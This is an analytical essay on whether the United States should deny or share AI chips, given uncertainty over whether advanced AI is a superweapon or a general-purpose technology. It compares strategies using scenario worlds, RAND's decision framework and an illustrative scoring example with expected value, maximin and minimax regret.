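# Choosing an AI Strategy That Works Whether Advanced AI Is a Superweapon or a General-Purpose Technology

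## The choice between denying and sharing AI computing power

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips that sit by the thousand in data centres, and only a few countries have much say over where those chips go. The United States has the most. In May 2025 it had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, and China had 15 per cent. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that most AI developers rely on, and cluster performance measures how well groups of them work together.)

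A government in that position has to decide who else gets the chips. It can keep them from its rivals, or spread them among friendly and undecided states in the hope that those states will build on its technology rather than a rival's. American policy has moved in both directions. In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations. It updated the rules in 2023 and added another in January 2025. The next administration repealed the January rule within months and announced in December 2025 that it would license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security then moved against the use of restricted chips over a network through third countries, with a rule announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Officials can defend each of these decisions only by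 assuming something about what AI will turn out to be.

### Why governments reach for chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list three technical inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and compute) and add the people who combine them. Training a model uses compute to process a large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its predictions improve. Running the finished model, called inference, uses compute to turn an input into an output, such as the next word of an answer. One training run takes vastly more compute than one inference, but users ask for so many inferences that most AI compute goes to running models. Amazon's cloud business once put the share at 90 per cent of its workload. A country short of chips therefore has trouble both building the best systems and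 putting any systems, including those built elsewhere, to wide use.

Chips are the easiest AI input for a government to control. Large numbers of them are hard to hide because they use so much power. A single cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A government can't cut off access to a published algorithm this way, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Officials can also count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but there is no good unit for measuring talent.

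A few companies also dominate the supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needed to produce them. Those shares may have changed since. Sastry and colleagues also estimated that data-centre AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so controls on them can leave ordinary computing unaffected.

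All this lets a government control chips, but that gives it only partial control over AI. Researchers used one GPU and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. Buyers whom a government cuts off will smuggle chips, rent them, or use larger numbers of weaker ones. Sastry and colleagues also expect better hardware and algorithms to weaken the control over time, because each year it takes less money to reach a given level of capability.

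### Two worlds and two policies

In a superweapon world, the first state to reach the most advanced AI gains a decisive military or strategic advantage, so even a short lead matters. In a general-purpose technology world, AI resembles electricity or computing, and states gain power by adopting it widely over years rather than through a single breakthrough.

The argument that a few months' lead could be decisive usually depends on AI systems that do AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine one such system working at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Even if research went only ten times faster than today, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a state that started six months before its rival would gain the equivalent of five years. That state might then build a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure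 in one attack, or sensors that locate hidden nuclear submarines and so undo the deterrence that depends on them.

People who expect AI to be a general-purpose technology see the contest differently. The Atlantic Council's *It’s time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a race over how societies think, work and make decisions, rather than for "a single superweapon". On this view a country pulls ahead when its factories, hospitals and armed forces use AI well, and when other countries' factories and hospitals run on its chips and models.

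Two policies correspond to these views of AI. Compute denial means preventing a rival from getting or using advanced chips. Partner diffusion means spreading chips, data centres and AI services to allied and non-aligned states so that they build on the supplying country's technology. A government could deny its rival and supply everyone else if chips stayed where the seller sent them, but they don't always. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. Rules strict enough to stop that also burden honest buyers in Singapore, who may then consider Chinese suppliers instead.

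If a government chooses denial and AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology, its chipmakers lose customers in the rival state, and the rival has a strong reason to build its own supply chain. Delaying the rival also doesn't postpone a decisive breakthrough, because in this case there isn't one. Partners that cannot count on deliveries have a good reason to look elsewhere, and China often bundles its technology with financing. Segal lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers that hope to gain as much from spreading AI through their economies as others gain from inventing it, and that would like to depend less on Washington and Beijing.

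Suppose the government chooses diffusion and advanced AI turns out to be a superweapon. Some of the chips, or access to them, would reach the rival through resale, rental or a partner's own dealings. The extra compute may let the rival train a decisive system first. Neither revenue from chip sales nor a friendly network of data centres abroad would make up for that.

Denying rivals computing power generally makes more sense if advanced AI is a superweapon than if it is a general-purpose technology, but there are exceptions in both cases. In an essay that Kritik Bakis republished as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, the US National Security Adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman sort the future into eight worlds, based on whether superintelligence (AI that far outpaces humans) is reachable, how easily rivals can copy a breakthrough, and whether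 China is racing for the frontier. Even if superintelligence is reachable, they think chip controls become nearly useless once China has built an adequate supply of chips for itself. If progress is bounded but hard to copy, they would still keep some controls, because slowing a competitor has value in a long commercial contest. The two cases differ most in how much it is worth giving up to deny rivals computing power.

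A government that denies chips too early may have used up its leverage by the time dangerous systems arrive. Denial gives the rival a stronger motive to make its own chips, and Sastry and colleagues warn that this could eventually produce a wholly separate supply chain that outsiders can no longer influence. But some analysts point out that China was working towards independence well before the October 2022 export controls. Nobody knows how much of the Chinese effort the controls caused, though the case against early denial depends heavily on it.

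### Chips as fissile material

*Superintelligence Strategy* is one of the clearest examples of a policy designed for a world in which advanced AI is a superweapon. It compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and rejects the comparison with electricity for leaving out the danger to national security. It argues that states should therefore treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would use site visits and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still in their data centres, and would verify that chips declared obsolete had been destroyed. New firmware would let a chip work out its location from signal delays and switch itself off in a country where it wasn't authorised.

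The reasoning depends on compute playing roughly the same role in AI as fissile material does in a bomb. To support this comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that goes into a model and its performance on standard tests. They also cite scaling laws, which describe how performance has regularly improved as compute has grown, over fifteen orders of magnitude.

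The paper proposes chip controls mainly to keep computing power from terrorists and other rogue actors, not to deny chips to China. For rival great powers it relies on deterrence. A state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect the others to sabotage its data centres, and so should hold back. The paper argues that an American attempt at monopoly would provoke such an attack. This strategy assumes that an AI system could be decisive and that computing power is the way to build one. If neither holds, the licences and inspections would merely burden ordinary commerce.

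Even if advanced AI is dangerous, the comparison with uranium is imperfect because capable models have many more uses than enriched uranium, as Sastry and colleagues note. A country that goes without chips therefore loses AI for medical research and translation as well as for weapons. But chips are a better target for controls in one respect. Some steps in making AI chips have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59.

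### The wall that was not there

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (26 February 2026) starts from the opposite expectation, that superintelligence is not close. It grants that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were close and could be reached only with American chips, because a delay of a few years would then have given the United States a permanent advantage. But it contends that AI scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest recent gains and leading models that were hard to tell apart, and that future progress would come from useful applications such as Anthropic's coding tool. On this view, strict controls shut American firms out of the top end of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips fill the gap, so the looser policy of December 2025 looked right.

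Results from the following months weakened the premise. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released a test of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that the best AI system scored 0.50 per cent. In July its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16 per cent for that Anthropic model. In September its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's latest model, on the setup the foundation uses to compare companies.

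The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that it was 97.6 per cent by September 2026. This comparison is looser because Epoch corrected the problem set between those dates and part of the rise may predate the commentary.

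Single tests can mislead, and a broader measure shows steadier progress, with neither a plateau nor a sudden acceleration. The top score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch finds since September 2024.

Given these scores, the Brookings description of modest gains no longer holds, though the new gains could still have come from better methods rather than sheer scale. Brookings also has an argument that does not depend on progress hitting a wall. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba produced strong models while the controls were in force, and Zhipu built its GLM-5 on domestic chips. If the controls do not work, fast progress is no reason to keep them. But the claim that they do not work needs its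 own evidence about what Chinese developers could have done with more and better chips.

The scores also don't show that AI has become a superweapon. For that, a lead in AI would have to turn into military or strategic power before rivals caught up. Puzzle scores don't measure whether a lead produces such power or how fast rivals catch up. AI could keep improving at this pace and still be a general-purpose technology like electricity, with several states reaching each new level within months of one another and differing mainly in how well they use it.

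The policy relied too heavily on one reading of a trend. The September results came about six months after the commentary. An official who had approved large sales in March, believing progress was over, could not have recalled the chips in the autumn. But an official who now takes the September scores as proof that advanced AI is a superweapon, and bans all sales, is making the same kind of bet. If progress stalls next year, the lost customers may already have settled on Chinese suppliers.

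### Acting without agreed odds

Analysts distinguish risk from deep uncertainty. Under risk, people know the odds or can agree on them. An insurer with long records of warehouse fires cannot tell which warehouse will burn, but it can set a price. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Two officials who disagree about whether AI will work like a bomb or like electricity face deep uncertainty, because they have no record of past superintelligences to settle the question.

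The choice about chips is deeply uncertain in every respect. Experts disagree about how AI will affect the world, with some comparing it to nuclear weapons and others to electricity, so they have no common basis for estimating the odds. Even if they knew the odds, they would disagree about values. An American official may accept a large commercial loss to keep a small military lead. A Gulf state that wants data centres may be unwilling to sacrifice anything for that lead, and it also worries that a foreign supplier can raise prices or cut off service for political reasons. Chinese officials would consider the delay caused by denying chips a harm, though American officials see it as the benefit.

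Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) argue in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that decision-makers in this position need more than analysis based on prediction. They could instead look for a robust strategy, which performs acceptably across many plausible futures but may not be the best in any of them. One example might be to supply partners with chips in limited batches, sending more only after inspectors confirm that the earlier ones are still in place. This would earn less than open sale if AI is a general-purpose technology, and more chips would leak than under a ban if it is a superweapon, but a government might find the results acceptable in both cases.

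A hedge is a measure, smaller than a strategy, that limits the damage if the future turns out differently from what one expects. For example, a government that expects AI to be a general-purpose technology might sell chips freely to partners but still pay inspectors to check where the chips are. Sullivan and Feldman recommend that policymakers choose the world they think most likely, fit policy to it, and then hedge against the worst outcomes in the other worlds. RAND relies less on a best guess and would look from the start for policies that hold up across a wide range of futures.

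Either way, a government has to pay for the protection, even if the danger never comes. If AI turns out to be a general-purpose technology, the inspectors still draw salaries and their visits annoy customers, though there may be little for them to prevent. If it turns out to be a superweapon, the inspectors still cost money, and some chips will get past them. Every hedge is worse than the ideal policy for a given world, so a hedge should be judged by what loss it prevents and how reliably.

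Some compromises fail that test. If a government sells a rival half the chips the rival wants, it gives up half the market, and the rival may still have enough to train the decisive system. Whether it does depends on how many chips such a system takes and how many the rival already has. A government that cannot estimate either number does not know whether the limit protects it at all.

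## Setting out the futures, goals and options

Before a government can tell whether a strategy for AI chips is robust, it has to write down which futures it is preparing for, what it can do, and what it wants. Robust decision making, RAND's method for choosing under deep uncertainty, starts with this step. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes ask which actions taken now would serve people's long-term interests, and they group the information needed to answer into four categories, abbreviated XLRM.

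X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which affect the outcome but which the decision-maker cannot control. L stands for policy levers, the actions the decision-maker can take. R stands for relationships, or how levers and uncertainties together produce outcomes, and M stands for measures of success. A city planning its water supply might put future rainfall under X, new reservoirs under L, a model of the river under R, and the number of days of water rationing under M. For a government deciding whether to deny or share computing power, the four rows might look like this.

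| Letter | What goes in the row | The choice about AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the government's control | How far AI progress goes; how easily others can copy a breakthrough; whether China is racing for the frontier; how many chips a decisive system would take |
| L | Policy levers | Which states may buy; which chips, and how many; whether customers own the chips or use them remotely; what conditions apply; when access ends |
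| R | Relationships between levers, uncertainties and outcomes | Fewer chips slow a rival's training and limit how many copies of a model it can run; shortages push a rival to make its own chips; sales to partners bring in revenue, and some of the chips leak |
| M | Measures of success | How long a rival takes to build a dangerous system; how many chips reach it; how many partners build on the supplier's technology; what partners gain and how exposed they are to a cut-off; the risk of accidents and war; cost |

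R is the weakest row because nobody has a model that estimates how large a military lead a given number of chips would produce. By comparison, water planners can run a model of a river thousands of times with different rainfall. The government has to rely on a list of if-then claims, which people can dispute as much as they dispute the future of AI. Two officials may both expect superintelligence by 2030 and still disagree about whether a chip ban would delay China by three years or three months.

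The contents of the M row depend on who fills it in. Sullivan and Feldman, in the January 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Kritik Bakis reposted, define success for the United States as using AI to strengthen national security, broad-based prosperity and democratic values, at home and among allies. Gulf and Chinese officials would fill in the row differently. If it holds only American measures, American officials may be surprised when partners turn down an offer that scored well on them. The measures should also stay separate for now, because combining them into one number requires weights that the parties disagree about.

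### Three questions and eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman fill in the X row with three questions. The first is whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress levels off for a time and systems may be superb at mathematics but poor at judgment. The second is whether others can easily copy a breakthrough. A rival might steal a model's weights, find ways to train on older hardware, or use distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Copying is hard if frontier AI also depends on special hardware, unusual data and experienced staff. The third is whether China is racing for the frontier or concentrating on adoption because it expects to imitate American advances later.

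Each question has two answers, which gives eight worlds.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What the contest is mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reaching the frontier first and securing it |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Managing an American lead that worries other countries |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Withstanding dangers that spread quickly |
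| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Making use of a brief American lead |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race, and early adoption |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Turning a comfortable lead into shared prosperity |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spreading one's systems abroad before the rival does |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Deployment and scale, as with 5G networks |

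The essay explicitly discusses export controls only for the four worlds in which China is racing. In World One, the United States would tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain, as far as it could enforce them, and would need its allies' help to stop circumvention. In World Three, the value of controls depends on why catching up is easy. They would be nearly useless if China has its own supply of chips, but they can still give the United States some time if the cause is theft, distillation or the rapid spread of new algorithms.

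In World Five, controls would still be valuable for slowing China, but the United States would have to take care that they did not delay its own sales elsewhere. American firms would need to get their systems into wide use before Chinese alternatives took hold. In World Seven, controls would do less good because China could quickly replicate what it was denied, and in extreme cases they could hurt American efforts to spread U.S. technology.

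Saying nothing about the other four worlds leaves a gap. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was holding back, China would probably start racing overnight. Any chips it had bought before then would already be in its data centres. A government that relaxes its controls because China isn't racing is therefore betting that China won't start while those chips are still useful.

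### What two worlds would hide

If officials planned only for a superweapon world, using denial, and a general-purpose technology world, using diffusion, they would miss World Three. In that world superintelligence is within reach, and Sullivan and Feldman think that letting a rival get it first, even briefly, would leave the United States exposed. But denial may do little to delay the rival. Suppose a chip ban would set the rival back two years if it had to train its own system. If its spies can copy the finished weights in a month, the ban no longer causes that delay, and the government would do better to focus on guarding the weights. The ban would keep some value because a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and a state with few chips can run few copies.

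They would also miss World Five, where no single breakthrough decides the contest but catching up is hard. A rival that is two years behind in chips and know-how may stay behind, while the leader's firms win customers who would find it expensive to switch. Denial here protects a commercial lead, which is worth less than the lead at stake in World One, so a government should impose fewer burdens on honest buyers to keep it.

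Even with superintelligence, World Three is a superweapon world only if a state can turn a lead of a few weeks or months into a lasting advantage. If rivals catch up first, several states will have the same systems, and each will depend mainly on its defences.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, separates takeoff, which is how fast AI improves once it matches people on key mental tasks, from diffusion, which is how fast the economy changes as a result. Systems could improve very quickly inside a few laboratories while hospitals and factories took decades to reorganise around them. An official who concluded from slow adoption that AI was just another general-purpose technology could be right about the economy but wrong about the military danger. There would then be a case for both the denial strategy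 and the diffusion strategy.

Even eight worlds leave out things that matter for chips. Sullivan and Feldman's account of World Three shows that "easy to catch up" may mean that a rival can copy models or that it can make enough chips. Asking about these separately would double the number of worlds to sixteen, which is too many for most meetings. A practical rule is to keep a question only if a different answer would change which option looks best. If officials would choose the same policy whether or not China was racing, because they wouldn't trust their reading of its intentions, they can replace that question with one about chip production.

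The worlds also lack dates. Suppose denial works only until China can make enough advanced chips for itself. Denial is then very valuable if superintelligence arrives before that point, but worth little if it arrives later. Segal writes that superintelligence could be three to five years away if performance keeps rising predictably with model size, data and computing power. An official who accepts that estimate still needs to estimate when China will be able to make enough advanced chips, because the value of denial depends on which comes first.

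A forecast date for human-level AI is useful only with a definition of the term. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two officials could both say "human-level AI" and mean events that the same experts place 69 years apart.

### Options between a ban and open sale

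A strategy combines several policy levers. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes three that people in and around the US government were considering in December 2024, based on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in several countries. The rules have changed several times since then, so the paper is a starting point for a list of options rather than a guide to current policy. It focuses on the treatment of third countries, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), rather than China.

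Winter-Levy calls the strictest strategy "control". It would keep advanced chips, large clusters and the weights of frontier models within a small group of countries: the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably allies such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE. Supporters fear that a host government could steal weights from a data centre on its soil, or seize the building if it thought a major breakthrough was near, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also worry that a race among four or five AI powers would leave less room for safety testing than a race between two.

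Supporters of diffusion want American firms to export as fast as they can, because the first supplier of cloud computing or AI software in a market is hard to dislodge. They argue that export controls often hurt the country that imposes them. American limits on commercial satellites may have helped foreign space industries grow, and Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mainly shrank the market for British firms. Some supporters accept limited controls on chips, but almost all oppose controls on software.

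According to Winter-Levy, these two camps often disagree about how soon and how suddenly AI will become transformative. Supporters of control tend to expect a superweapon world within a few years, while supporters of diffusion tend to expect a general-purpose technology world.

A third strategy, leverage, trades access for something the United States wants. In the narrow version, the buyer might agree to protect model weights, report AI incidents, check who is using its data centres, and keep a register of chips. In the broad version, it might distance itself from the Chinese technology company Huawei, vote with the United States at the United Nations, or allow American military bases. Only the narrow version deals directly with the danger that the chips themselves create. A vote at the United Nations may be worth having, but it doesn't stop chips from being moved elsewhere. The broad version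 would count as a conditional option only if the supplier could check that the buyer was keeping its promise and limit access if it wasn't.

Using chips as leverage also takes time, and the parties may misjudge what the chips are worth. G42, an Emirati technology company, reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, but Microsoft still complained about the long wait for licences to ship equipment for their partnership. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government used the delay as evidence that the United States was an unreliable partner. An industry source told him that limits on the number of chips for each country would act as a "trustometer", a public ranking of which countries Washington trusts.

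Because chips can leak from partners to rivals, a list of options has to say what each group gets.

| Option | The rival | Partner states |
|---|---|---|
| Full denial | No advanced chips and no remote access | Chips for a few close allies only |
| Remote access for partners | No advanced chips and no remote access | Most use chips in data centres that the supplier's firms own |
| Conditional sale to partners | No advanced chips and no remote access | Chips with limits on number, security rules and inspections |
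| Open sale to partners | No advanced chips and no remote access | Chips without special conditions |
| Limited sale to the rival | Weaker chips, or a capped number | Chips with or without conditions |
| Open sale | Chips without special conditions | Chips without special conditions |

Actual policies combine options from different rows. In December 2025 the United States decided to license H200 sales to China, which was a limited sale to a rival, while the later rule on remote access through third countries was a form of denial. A government can also choose one row for Japan and another for the UAE. The table is mainly useful for reminding people to consider the options between the top and bottom rows.

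### Testing an option against more than one world

Sullivan and Feldman advise fitting policy to the most likely world, which they call the base case, and then hedging. Officials can use this advice to test each major policy. They would ask whether the policy makes sense in the base case, and then how to adjust it for the worlds in which the United States is most exposed, such as World One, even if those worlds seem unlikely. They should also note which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do serious damage if the base case were wrong. Sullivan and Feldman also recommend keeping a plan ready for each of the eight worlds.

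An official's base case might be World Seven, in which AI is bounded, copying is easy and China is racing. Open sale to partners fits that world well, because it matters most whose systems spread first. It fits World One much less well, because some of the chips could end up training a Chinese system and nobody could get them back. The official might therefore leave ordinary sales alone and attach conditions only to clusters large enough to train a frontier model. Those conditions would annoy a few big customers and perhaps lose some orders if World Seven arrives, but they would leave the government with some access it can limit or withdraw if World One does.

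A contract for remote access is easier to reverse than a sale or a ban, because sold chips and lost customers are both hard to get back.

A weakness of the procedure is that somebody has to choose the base case, which reopens the argument about odds. Officials who can't agree could run the test once from each person's preferred base case. If the official who starts from World Seven and a colleague who starts from World One both end up wanting conditions on large clusters, they can adopt them without settling which world is likelier. If they reach very different conclusions, they know that the odds matter to their choice and that they need a way to compare the options despite the dispute.

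Sarma and colleagues rely even less on probabilities at this stage. They would use AI forecasts to build scenarios, and advise against planning around a single predicted date. They suggest that governments choose scenarios by asking whether each is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Language models drafted most of their report, with researchers directing and checking the work. It compiles published forecasts and offers no new evidence, but its advice doesn't depend on any one forecast being right.

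The report also distinguishes investments that are useful across scenarios from strategies that suit only a particular timeline. For governments, the first group includes technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking AI progress, and forums for international coordination. These stay useful because they don't depend on a particular AI design. Strict near-term safety rules make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon.

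Sarma and colleagues don't sort chip policies this way, but by their logic, full denial and open sale would each be a bet on a particular future. Staff who can trace chips and judge what a new model can do would be useful under either policy or anything in between. However, a government with excellent evaluators must still approve or refuse the next chip shipment to the Gulf, and the evaluators may not yet know which answer is right.

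The report has two other limits as a guide to chip policy. It largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, and it doesn't develop a scenario in which AI stalls for years. A chip strategy needs that scenario because denial would prevent the least danger during a long stall, while its commercial costs kept adding up. The report also says that many of its recommended preparations would not be ready in time if powerful AI arrives within a few years, as some company leaders expect.

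### Common errors and their signs

A goal can assume one of the two futures, and so settle the choice of strategy before anyone has compared the options. Winter-Levy quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who asked whether a Middle Eastern dictatorship should control the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project. Anyone who accepts that comparison has already assumed that advanced AI is a superweapon. Winter-Levy also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted American open-source models to spread freely and bring American and Western AI to "absolute global dominance". That goal makes most sense if power comes from wide adoption.

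A goal that is worth pursuing in only some of the eight worlds shows this error. "Keep China two years behind" is an example, since a two-year lag might be decisive in World One and matter little in World Eight. Officials can fix such a goal by asking what they want the two years for. "Limit the harm that a rival's AI can do to us" and "increase what we and our partners gain from AI" are sensible goals in all eight worlds, though they are harder to measure.

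Another error is to consider only the two extremes, a ban and open sale. People make this error when they treat an argument against one as an argument for the other. Evidence that smugglers are getting round a ban counts against that ban, but it doesn't show that open sale is better than remote access or conditional sale. Including an option to sell half as many chips doesn't add much to the range of options, because it changes only the quantity sold and not the terms for ownership, inspection or withdrawal.

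The scenarios may be unevenly developed. People are drawn to stories that turn on a single dramatic event, and they find slow, piecemeal change harder to imagine. A superweapon therefore makes a better story than the gradual adoption of software by hospitals and ministries, even if gradual adoption would shift more power in the end. If one scenario has a month-by-month plot and the other has only a paragraph, the team should develop the shorter one fully before comparing anything.

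The hardest error to notice is treating something as fixed when the policy itself would change it. Sullivan and Feldman accept that American decisions, especially on export controls, can make catching up easier or harder. They also think China's decision to race will depend partly on how fast it believes AI is advancing. Forecasts can also affect what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the pace of improvement in computer chips that became a target because chipmakers feared falling behind it. Similarly, if the American government announced that AI was a superweapon, it might persuade China to race.

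A table contains this error if it shows the same figure for Chinese chip production under full denial and under open sale. Part of that production belongs under X and part under R, but nobody knows the proportions, and the analysis of how rivals would respond comes later. For now, officials can at least ask forecasters for two estimates of how many advanced chips China would make in 2029, one if the United States sold chips to it and one if the United States refused.

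## Comparing strategies when the odds are disputed

Once officials have listed their possible futures, goals and options, they still have to choose an option. The usual method is to weight each outcome by its probability and take the option with the best average, but these officials disagree about the probabilities. The disagreement matters a great deal for chip export controls because, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, their effectiveness depends above all on whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or takes a decade or more.

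Sharing information may not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Waiting for better evidence has benefits and drawbacks, and the government must still approve or refuse the next shipment in the meantime.

Analysts have several rules for choosing a strategy. Expected value uses probabilities, though they may not need to be exact, while maximin, minimax regret and satisficing use none. A small example shows how the rules work and when they lead to different choices.

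### Three strategies in two worlds

Suppose a government has narrowed its options to full denial, diffusion through open sale to partners, and conditional access. Under conditional access, partners get chips, or the use of them, on terms that the supplier can check, limit or withdraw. Officials then score each strategy in each world.

| Strategy | Superweapon world | General-purpose technology world |
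|---|---|---|
| Denial | 70 | 40 |
| Diffusion | 10 | 90 |
| Conditional access | 55 | 75 |

These scores are invented for illustration. Higher is better, and the scale has no maximum. Denial scores higher than diffusion in the superweapon world and lower in the general-purpose technology world. Conditional access loses a few points to leaks in the superweapon world and to customers who dislike its terms in the general-purpose technology world.

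To keep the arithmetic simple, each score combines security, money and partners' goodwill into one number from the supplying government's point of view. A Gulf official might score denial near zero in both worlds.

### Expected value and break-even odds

A strategy's expected value is the sum of its scores in the two worlds, each weighted by that world's probability. If p is the probability of the superweapon world, then the probability of the general-purpose technology world is 1 − p.

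| Strategy | Expected value | If p is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 70p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 30p | 55 |
| Diffusion | 10p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 80p | 50 |
| Conditional access | 55p + 75(1 − p) = 75 − 20p | 65 |

Conditional access has the highest expected value at even odds, and it remains the best of the three strategies for any p between 0.25 and 0.70. These limits are break-even probabilities, the values of p at which two strategies are equally good. Conditional access and diffusion break even when 75 − 20p = 90 − 80p, at p = 0.25. Conditional access and denial break even when 75 − 20p = 40 + 30p, at p = 0.70.

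If conditional access were not an option, the officials would have to argue about whether p exceeds about 0.45, the point above which denial beats diffusion. An official who put p at 0.3 would want diffusion, and a colleague who put it at 0.65 would want denial. Both would choose conditional access if it were available, so they could stop arguing about p.

Officials with more extreme views would still disagree about the best strategy, but conditional access would be a close second for each of them. At p = 0.1, diffusion is worth 82 points, conditional access 73 and denial 43. At p = 0.8, denial is worth 64, conditional access 59 and diffusion 26. An official at either probability would give up at most 9 points by accepting conditional access, but nearly 40 by accepting the other's first choice.

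If officials treat the worlds as equally likely, the answer depends on how many worlds they list, even when they have learned nothing new about AI. With two worlds, equal odds make p 0.5. With the eight worlds of the previous section, officials might count only two as superweapon worlds, those in which superintelligence is reachable and rivals find it hard to catch up. Equal odds would then make p 0.25, and conditional access would only tie with diffusion.

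### Choosing without probabilities

Under maximin, a government chooses the strategy whose lowest possible score is highest. The lowest scores are 40 for denial, 10 for diffusion and 55 for conditional access, so the government would choose conditional access.

Under minimax regret, a government chooses the strategy whose largest regret across the two worlds is smallest. A strategy's regret in a given world is the gap between its score and the best score available there. The best score is 70 in the superweapon world and 90 in the general-purpose technology world. Diffusion scores 10 in the superweapon world, so its regret there is 60.

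Satisficing means setting a minimum standard and accepting any strategy that meets it. Here the standard is at least 50 points in both worlds.

| Strategy | Lowest score | Regret, superweapon world | Regret, general-purpose world | Largest regret | At least 50 in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 | No |
| Diffusion | 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 | No |
| Conditional access | 55 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Yes |

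Conditional access ranks first under all three rules. It scores within 15 points of the best strategy in both worlds, though it isn't the best in either.

Climate economists use minimax regret for a similar problem. Their models of the economy and the climate rest on different theories, and there is no strong consensus on how likely each is to be right. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) describes the rule as a way to consider what happens if we are wrong and how much better we could have done. The rule favoured faster cuts in emissions. Minimax regret can therefore favour strong action over a cautious middle course when too little action would leave the larger regret.

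### When conditional access leaks

The scores above assume that the conditions mostly work. Suppose instead that the rival still gets many chips, or the use of them, and that this lowers the score for conditional access from 55 points to 30 in the superweapon world but leaves it at 75 in the general-purpose technology world.

The expected value of conditional access is now 75 − 45p. That is higher than diffusion's only when p is above about 0.43, and higher than denial's only when p is below about 0.47. Nobody can estimate the odds of a superweapon world to within four percentage points, so expected value no longer gives officials a practical reason to agree on conditional access.

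The other rules now give different results. Minimax regret still favors conditional access, whose largest regret is 40, compared with 50 for denial and 60 for diffusion. Maximin would lead the government to choose denial, whose lowest score is 40, compared with 30 for conditional access and 10 for diffusion. No strategy satisfices, because none reaches 50 points in both worlds. The officials would have to lower their standard or find a better strategy.

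They can also ask how many points conditional access must keep in the superweapon world to win under each rule.

| Test | Points that conditional access needs in the superweapon world |
|---|---|
| Satisficing, with a standard of 50 | 50 or more |
| Best under maximin | More than 40 |
| Best on expected value for at least some odds | More than 28 |
| Best under minimax regret | More than 20 |

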